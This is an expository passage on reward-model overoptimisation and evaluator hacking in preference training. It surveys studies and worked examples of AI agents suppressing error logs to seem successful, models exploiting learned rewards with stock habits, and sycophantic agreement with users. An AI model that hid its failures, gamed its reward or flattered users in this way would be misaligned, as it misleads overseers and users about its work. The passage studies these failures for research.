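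Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the search converges, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. The minimum may be tolerable, but they show that loss is guaranteed if two conditions hold. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, because each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less while the sacrifice grows.

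If answers are limited in length and evaluators reward clear explanations but never check the caveats, training can replace the caveats with more explanation. Early on, this may well improve the answers, so a good result from mild optimisation is weak evidence that further optimisation will help.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system could leave everything outside its objective unchanged, or people could keep updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. In their model, doing both reaches the best possible state. But the first requires control over things that nobody has listed, and the second requires people to see the whole state and know what each part is worth to them, which evaluators often can't do.

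Small errors in a reward can also add up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a system that can earn a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. In the flawed reward, each step spent waiting at an intermediate stage earns a twentieth as much as reaching the goal, so the best policy is to wait there forever. If the goal is worth 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, waiting earns 5 per step, while repeatedly reaching the goal earns an average of 0.1. An evaluator who gives a little credit for visible progress could create the same incentive.

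### How learned rewards behave under pressure

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far learned rewards can be optimised. A gold model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each.

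The learned reward went on rising as they optimised harder, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and setting the gold score to zero at the start, they fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls more gently, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

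Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The second can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, $b$ shrank steadily with size while $a$ hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters had less room to improve than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

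Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because quality would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make answers worse. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones they tested did not.

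We can learn little from these experiments about the errors of real people, because the gold model couldn't be wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since people sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If the gold model had had the blind spot described above, the faulty outputs would have scored highest, and the gold curve might never have turned down. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the small ones may have predicted the gold model's scores better than they would have predicted people's judgements.

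Disagreement among evaluators seems to be a smaller problem than shared mistakes, because random mistakes average out over a large dataset. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, about a third of their 300,000 labels changed, but the gains still grew with the number of comparisons roughly as their theory predicts.

### Over-optimisation in current models

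The same pattern appears in later methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and its relatives. Wang and colleagues report a theoretical result that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This result can't cover every kind of error, since quality never falls with the noisy evaluator above.

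They also describe work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These did better than verdict-only models on fixed data, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once researchers trained another model against them. As with the blind spot, a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs did not show how well it would stand up to optimisation.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The learned counselling reward came from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the learned writing reward came from people's choices between stories. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks.

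Both learned rewards kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and its score on the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

People might not have caught this while rating. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is fine, as Baldo and colleagues note, but a psychologist comparing two replies can't see that most of the others begin the same way. So part of the problem may be that people were asked to judge outputs in isolation. But Baldo and colleagues did not ask psychologists to compare the late replies with earlier ones, and language models scored the counselling benchmark. Their results show that the learned reward and the benchmark scores diverged, but not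 whether human approval would have fallen too.

Two attempted fixes failed to stop the benchmark score from rising and then falling. The first had the language model hold several turns of conversation with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could see repeated openings. The second added about 15,000 comparisons targeting known bad habits to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the language model mostly found different habits to exploit.

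Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the reward model would bring limited benefits. If their curve for reinforcement learning holds in every round, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining also doesn't change the share of the score that comes from noise.

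Baldo and colleagues got better results by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly and wrote a rule against them, and a third checked every output against the rules. The counselling score then peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. This method can only deal with habits that the second model identifies as bad, so it would probably miss an error that the second model also rates as good work.

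### Early stopping, KL penalties and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. With the blind-spot evaluator, stopping at 70 draws instead of 1,000 would raise expected quality from −0.7 to 2.0. It is hard to know when to stop, because the evaluator's score doesn't fall when quality does.

Developers can catch some reward-model errors by scoring outputs with a second measure. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on preference training, describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised against one model and tracked the scores from the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This method detects errors peculiar to one reward model, but not errors in the comparisons themselves, because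 both halves came from the same process and would share them. To find those, developers need a test closer to the intended objective, such as a slow expert review of a small sample.

A KL penalty limits how common rare outputs can become, even if nobody knows which ones are bad. This is useful when the limit is tight, but 10 nats is enough for a model to produce only outputs that the base model would give once in 22,000 attempts. Best-of-n has a stricter limit, since n draws can make an output at most n times as probable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats best-of-n as already KL-regularised unless n grows exponentially. This may explain why adding an explicit penalty to it has brought little improvement.

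Researchers disagree about whether a penalty does more than slow training down. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, which is consistent with their letting the model move further. Lambert says that a larger penalty reduces over-optimisation even at a given KL divergence, which conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty is useful on either view, but someone still has to decide how far the model may move.

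Developers try to reduce the errors directly by training an ensemble of reward models and combining their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If four models each had errors as large as the noisy evaluator's, and those errors were independent, averaging the scores would cut the error variance to a quarter. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs would have an average quality of 2.24 instead of 1.77. If the models shared half of the error variance, the figure would be 1.97, and even an unlimited number of models could raise it only to 2.05. If they shared all of it, the ensemble would be no better than one model.

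*From Curiosity to Caution* cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share any mistake that most of the evaluators made, and taking the lowest score doesn't help if every model gives the faulty output a high one. An ensemble can therefore make the learned reward a better predictor of human judgement, but a better prediction of what the evaluator with the blind spot prefers would still rank the faulty outputs first.

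## When the evaluator cannot see what was done

People misjudged the robot hand because they couldn't judge depth from the video. Evaluators of language models can miss far more. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never sees, a coding agent may write logs thousands of lines long, and a booking assistant may report success after its booking tool has failed. These are cases of partial observability, in which an evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused.

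*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the effects of preference training when the evaluator cannot see what was done. The evaluator sees an observation, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and rates it by the expected quality of the result under that belief.

Write $\vec{s}$ for the full history of what happened and $G(\vec{s})$ for its return, which is the total reward the evaluator would give it if they knew everything. The evaluator sees only the log $O(\vec{s})$. Their belief $B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))$ is the probability they give to each possible history $\vec{s}'$ after reading it. The judged return is then

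$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

The evaluator's choice between two logs follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with judged returns as the scores. The evaluator is therefore assumed to know what they want and, apart from random mistakes, to err only because of their beliefs. Two histories that leave the same log always get the same judged return.

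For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average judged return. These correspond to $R^*$ and $R_{\text{human}}$. Suppose that developers train a reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything, and that each history always produces the same log. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons the learned reward converges to $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, so optimising it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. The learned reward then predicts human judgement perfectly, and any harm from optimising it is evaluator hacking. Lang and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

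### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1 and a visible failure −1, so an honest attempt has a true value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The evaluator can see the outcome in the log, so they also value the attempt at 0.2 on average.

The agent could suppress error messages instead. A success would still appear in the log, but a failure would leave it empty. Hidden errors are harder to fix, which lowers the true value to 0.1. The evaluator dislikes the practice and docks 0.3 every time, but believes with probability $p$ that an empty log means success. Before the deduction, they therefore value an empty log at $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, and the judged value of hiding errors is

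$$0.6 + 0.4\,(2p - 1) - 0.3 = 0.8p - 0.1$$

This is more than 0.2 when $p$ is above 0.375. At $p = 0.5$, the evaluator values hiding at 0.3 and honesty at 0.2, although hiding is really worth half as much as honesty. The evaluator doesn't have to be gullible to prefer hiding. At $p = 0.4$, they still prefer it, even though they think an empty log more likely means failure and deduct three times the value that hiding actually loses.

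An agent gains from hiding failures when $p$ exceeds the deduction divided by twice the failure rate. For an agent that fails half the time, this threshold is 0.3. An agent that fails 10% of the time never gains, because the deduction applies every time and it has few failures to hide. The incentive is therefore strongest on hard tasks, where evaluators most need to know about failures.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

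Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into overestimation and underestimation:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})) \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

Averaging over everything a policy does gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true value:

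- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It looks better and makes the evaluator overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference. It reduces underestimation, but its true value is lower.

Hiding errors, as in the example above, is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed about it, but the meeting is less useful.

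Their main theorem applies when each history always produces the same log. Let $\pi^*$ have the highest true value and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ the highest judged value, and suppose that $\pi^*$ does not also have the highest judged value, nor $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ the highest true value. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For every history, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so averaging gives

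$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so it can only grow if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Overestimation that rises along with $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and underestimation that falls along with $J$ is overjustification.

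The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how bad they are. Applying it to training also requires assuming unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that finds the best policy. Its names for failures can be surprising because they depend on comparisons of averages. To add numbers to one of the paper's examples, suppose an option worth 10 leaves the same log as one worth −30, and an option worth 2 leaves the same log as one worth 1. An evaluator who considers the two options behind each log equally likely values the logs at −10 and 1.5. Training can then settle on the option worth 2, which is better than it looks but much worse than the best. This counts as overjustification, even though the agent did nothing to justify its behaviour. The example also shows that developers can't find every failure by looking for outputs that people overrate.

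### Hidden errors and verbose logs

In the paper's two main examples, an agent works in a computer terminal and the evaluator reads the log. In one, the agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on it. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A visible failure to install CUDA subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 6. The agent can discard error messages, but a success always appears in the log.

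If CUDA installs half the time, an honest attempt is worth 3.5 on average and one that hides errors is worth 3. A log that shows only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped after installing them or that it hid a failed CUDA installation. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely rates that log −2, compared with −4 for a visible failure. The evaluator's average rating is therefore 4.5 for hiding errors and 3.5 for honesty. Training selects hiding unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure.

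An evaluator's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, because attempting CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a drivers-only log hides a failed attempt values stopping at −4.4. Training then selects attempting CUDA with any errors visible, even though the attempt will probably fail, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing. With a more trusting evaluator, training selects attempting CUDA and hiding any failure. Training never selects stopping, whatever the evaluator believes, because stopping always produces the ambiguous drivers-only log, while an agent that hides failures produces that log only when the installation fails and otherwise shows a success.

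In the other example, the agent installs Python for a reward of 1 and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 to the reward and failure subtracts 1. Under the default settings, a successful installation adds nothing to the log. A verbose setting records the success in a long log, which subtracts 1 because the evaluator would rather not read it. With a 50% chance of success, the expected reward is 3 for the default attempt, 2.5 for the verbose attempt and 1 for stopping after Python.

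An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success judges the Python-only log at 5.5, so the agent learns to stop after Python and get credit for NumPy. An evaluator who is only 10% sure judges the same log at 1.5, so the agent learns to use the verbose setting. Training never selects the default attempt, because it produces the Python-only log only when it succeeds, while stopping produces that log every time. Telling evaluators to be more or less trusting would therefore change which failure occurs but wouldn't prevent it.

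Lang and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with a simulated evaluator and a range of beliefs and penalties. The trained agent's behaviour changed where the theory predicted, except in four of the NumPy settings. These experiments confirm the calculations, but they can't show what real people infer from a silent log.

### What more comparisons cannot settle

Part of the trouble is that developers treat the evaluator as someone who saw everything. Suppose they instead know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, and have unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that people's choices then determine the true return up to a constant and a set of possible changes that they call the ambiguity. A change $G'$ belongs to this set if it could come from some change in the rewards and

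$$\sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G'(\vec{s}) = 0 \quad \text{for every log } \vec{o}$$

Adding such a change to the true return doesn't alter the probability of any choice, so more comparisons of the same kind can't rule it out.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it discarded them. If the reward for success with errors discarded rises by 4 and the reward for ordinary success falls by 1, the expected reward for a successful log stays the same (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), so the evaluator would make the same choices. But if CUDA installs half the time, an attempt that shows errors now earns an average reward of 3 and one that discards them earns 5, so an agent trained on the new rewards would discard errors.

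The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The developers can infer from the evaluator's choices among the other logs that stopping after Python is worth 1. If the evaluator is 10% sure that silence means success and values the silent log at 1.5, the developers can solve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 1.5 to find that a quiet success is worth 6.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that models the evaluator's beliefs, in four settings:

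| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about the silent log | Ordinary training | Training that models beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Visible attempt |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Visible attempt | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Default attempt | Default attempt |
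| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose attempt | Default attempt | Default attempt |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four settings, but Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the evaluator's choices there fit other rewards too. They also give a case in which some of the rewards that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training, so a correct model of the evaluator does not guarantee improvement.

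Known random noise is easier to correct. If an evaluator mistakes each of two options for the other a third of the time, and allows for this, the difference between the judged values is a third of the true difference. Developers who know the error rate can multiply the judged difference by three to recover the true one. If there is no ambiguity to begin with, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

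A similar limit applies when the learning system, rather than the evaluator, sees only part of the situation, such as a chatbot that has to guess its user's goals from their messages. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in the learned reward for this case. More comparisons shrink one term in the bound but not another, which comes from the system's faulty model of what it can't see.

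### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down the probability that a person gives to every possible history of a complex task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these histories with features, such as whether the code works or whether the agent hid an error. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature and rates an observation based on these values and how strongly they believe each feature is present. This model also covers people who see everything but can't interpret it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too advanced for them.

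The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose every log leaves the evaluator thinking that a working program and a hidden error are equally likely. The ratings then reveal only the average of the two values. If developers add one log that clearly shows a working program, they learn its value and can work out the other. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of the combinations the evaluator expects on seeing the various observations. These observations need not come from the hard tasks, so developers could learn what people value from cases that people understand.

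Developers also don't need to know the evaluator's features exactly. Lang and Forré show that a different model works if it can represent every pair of true values and ratings that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A model with more features meets the first condition more easily but can fail the second, because the ratings then have to determine more values. They suggest building such a model from a large language model's internal features, but they present this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it.

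### Evaluators who are not rational

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected returns. They call their assumption optimistic because they expect real evaluators to do at least as badly. One of their examples shows that no way of choosing between logs is always safe. An agent has three options, and the best one usually leaves the same log as a mediocre one but occasionally leaves the same log as the third. Training doesn't pick the best option, whichever log evaluators prefer. If they prefer the first log, training picks the mediocre option, which produces that log every time. If they prefer the other log, training picks the third option.

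Irrational evaluators can still do better than rational ones in some cases. An evaluator who rejected every empty log, whatever they believed about the agent, would remove the incentive to hide errors in the 60% example. The same rule would encourage verbose logging in the NumPy example, so its value depends on the task.

How much developers can infer from people's preferences also depends on how they assume people choose. People might compare two clips by adding up the reward in each, or by how far each falls short of the best available behaviour. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the second, regret-based model makes it easier to identify the reward. But using this model doesn't help an evaluator tell apart two histories that leave the same log.

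A more important assumption may be that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how its environment works, and updates their beliefs perfectly. In the 60% example, an evaluator who knew that the agent discarded errors and that successes always appeared in the log would set $p$ to zero. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that people can form accurate probabilities even about an assistant that withholds information, if they know its policy or know how it started and how it is updated.

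Evaluators in practice rarely know this much. Even if they learned to distrust empty logs, a reward model fitted to their old choices would keep rewarding such logs until developers collected new choices. Evaluators who judge only after they know the outcome would depend less on such beliefs.

Withholding information isn't always against the evaluator's interests. In the model that Emmons and colleagues study, the assistant has the same objective as the person but has to learn what it is. It can still have reason to take an action that reveals less to the person than an equivalent one would. One reason is to learn the person's preferences from the choices they make without the information. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

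An assistant may also have reason to withhold information when people choose imperfectly. Suppose one option is better than another by either 2.5 or 7.5 points, with equal probability, and the person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. If they know the difference, they choose wrongly 7.6% of the time when it is 2.5 and almost never when it is 7.5, and lose about 0.10 points on average. If they don't know, they act on the expected difference of 5, choose wrongly only 0.7% of the time, and lose about 0.03 points, so the assistant helps by not telling them. A rule against ever withholding information would therefore make some choices worse, and finding that a system has hidden something isn't enough to show that it has hacked its evaluator.

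## When evaluators reward agreement, length or confidence

An evaluator who can see everything may still misjudge an answer because of how it is written. For example, people may favour answers that agree with the user, are long or sound confident. Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Suppose raters compare two answers to a user who holds a false belief. The answer that corrects the user is 1 point better, but every rater adds a bonus of 1.5 points to the answer that agrees. Each rater's comparison contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single rater picks the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Averaging over 100 raters reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.2 points but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the panel picks the agreeing answer 99% of the time. If the bonus were only 0.5 points, a single rater would pick the agreeing answer 40%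 of the time and the panel less than 1% of the time. More raters therefore help only if the shared bias is smaller than the real difference in quality.

Majority voting can also exaggerate a bias in the training data. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer and developers collect one vote per pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a score 0.41 higher than the other. If developers instead record the majority verdict of five raters, the agreeing answer wins 68% of the time and the difference in scores grows to 0.77.

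### Early evidence on agreement

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unwarranted. The best-known evidence that raters encourage it comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five AI assistants that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user added that they were really not sure. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

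To find out whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which response people had chosen in 71% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

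Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a persuasive response that agreed with the user, picking the best of 4,096 drafts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though part of that preference may have been for detail. The agreeing response usually lost to corrections that explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

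Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, and majority voting did not solve this. This would be expected if raters see less difference in accuracy on hard questions and so rely more on persuasiveness. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so a wish to hear their own stated views confirmed can't explain their choices.

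### Length and confidence

Length can account for most of what a model gains from preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three tasks and compared the learned reward of answers of similar length before and after training. On one task, which used human preferences between answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in learned reward remained in this comparison. The figure was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

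The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only how close an answer's length was to a target. On the general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. The judges' preference for length doesn't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight drafts gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time.

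It is unclear how much of this bias comes from the raters. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but on the general questions the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Training therefore seems to have amplified a slight human preference into the reward model's main criterion, which is closer to reward-model over-optimisation than to evaluator hacking.

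*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives more direct evidence that confident wording misleads people. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously. They then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with the errors they found themselves in a careful check of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, yet the crowdworkers reported more errors in them. The researchers pooled several people's annotations of each answer, so this was not the result of one careless rater.

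Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. But the overall ratings reflected errors poorly, since a factual mistake lowered them much less than a refusal to answer did. Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. However, the comparison included few models, so other differences between them could explain this.

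### More recent evidence on agreement

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate the two by having a language model assess whether users' claims in three datasets of human preferences are valid and rate how far each response agrees with them. In a check on 299 examples, the model's labels matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time.

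The table shows how often evaluators preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers act as users. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using chatbots on a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
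| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and in much of the data agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is hard to dismiss, because it is the largest in the table and concerns claims that the responses should have challenged. Unlike the statistical model of Sharma and colleagues, these figures don't adjust for other qualities of the responses, so some agreeable responses may have won because they were clearer.

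Even a justified preference for agreement could mislead a reward model. If most users' claims in the training data are valid, the model may learn to score agreement highly even when a claim is false. The error would then come from the reward model, since the raters were right about the cases they saw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they could not check whether this happens.

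Sycophancy varied widely across the 14 language models they tested. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 48% of responses to about 3,300 messages designed to invite undue agreement were sycophantic. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised this rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models also agreed unduly with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from the most open users. Raters also preferred agreeable responses more strongly when users seemed unwilling, which suggests but does not establish a connection between raters' preferences and the models' behaviour.

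Other tests have found higher rates. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 research in which seven model families agreed with users' incorrect opinions 64% of the time on average. Differences in the questions may explain the higher rates as much as differences in the models.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for agreement. They then trained copies of a small language model, using a judge that followed either these instructions or ones favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, copies trained with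 the original instructions agreed unduly 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite instructions. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. Training on 20 values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions, so the effect depends on how developers word the instructions.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

A bias in the learned reward does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy fell when they used best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, but some kinds rose during reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues explain when optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy.

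Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ agrees with it and 0 if it does not. The average of $A$ is then the share of responses that agree. For KL-regularised training, their first theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(A,\; e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}\right)}{Z}$$

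where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}$ over the base model's responses. The proof takes two steps. Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}/Z$, so the new share of agreement is the base model's average of $A\,e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old share leaves the covariance over $Z$. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to go with a high value of $e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}$ among the base model's own responses.

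Let $p$ be the share of base responses that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}$ among responses that agree and responses that correct the user. The change in the share is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose 30% of base responses agree, agreement gets a reward of 1, correction gets a reward of 0.5, and $\beta = 2$. Then $m_1 = e^2 \approx 7.39$, $m_0 = e \approx 2.72$, and $Z \approx 0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72 \approx 4.12$. The share of responses that agree rises by $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (7.39 - 2.72) / 4.12$, or about 24 percentage points, to 54%.

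Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training changes a base model less when its behaviour is already consistent. If only 1% of its responses agreed, the same training would raise the share to 2.7%. Making the base model more reliable therefore partly protects against biased raters.

For best-of-n, the corresponding theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(A,\; U^{n-1}\right)$$

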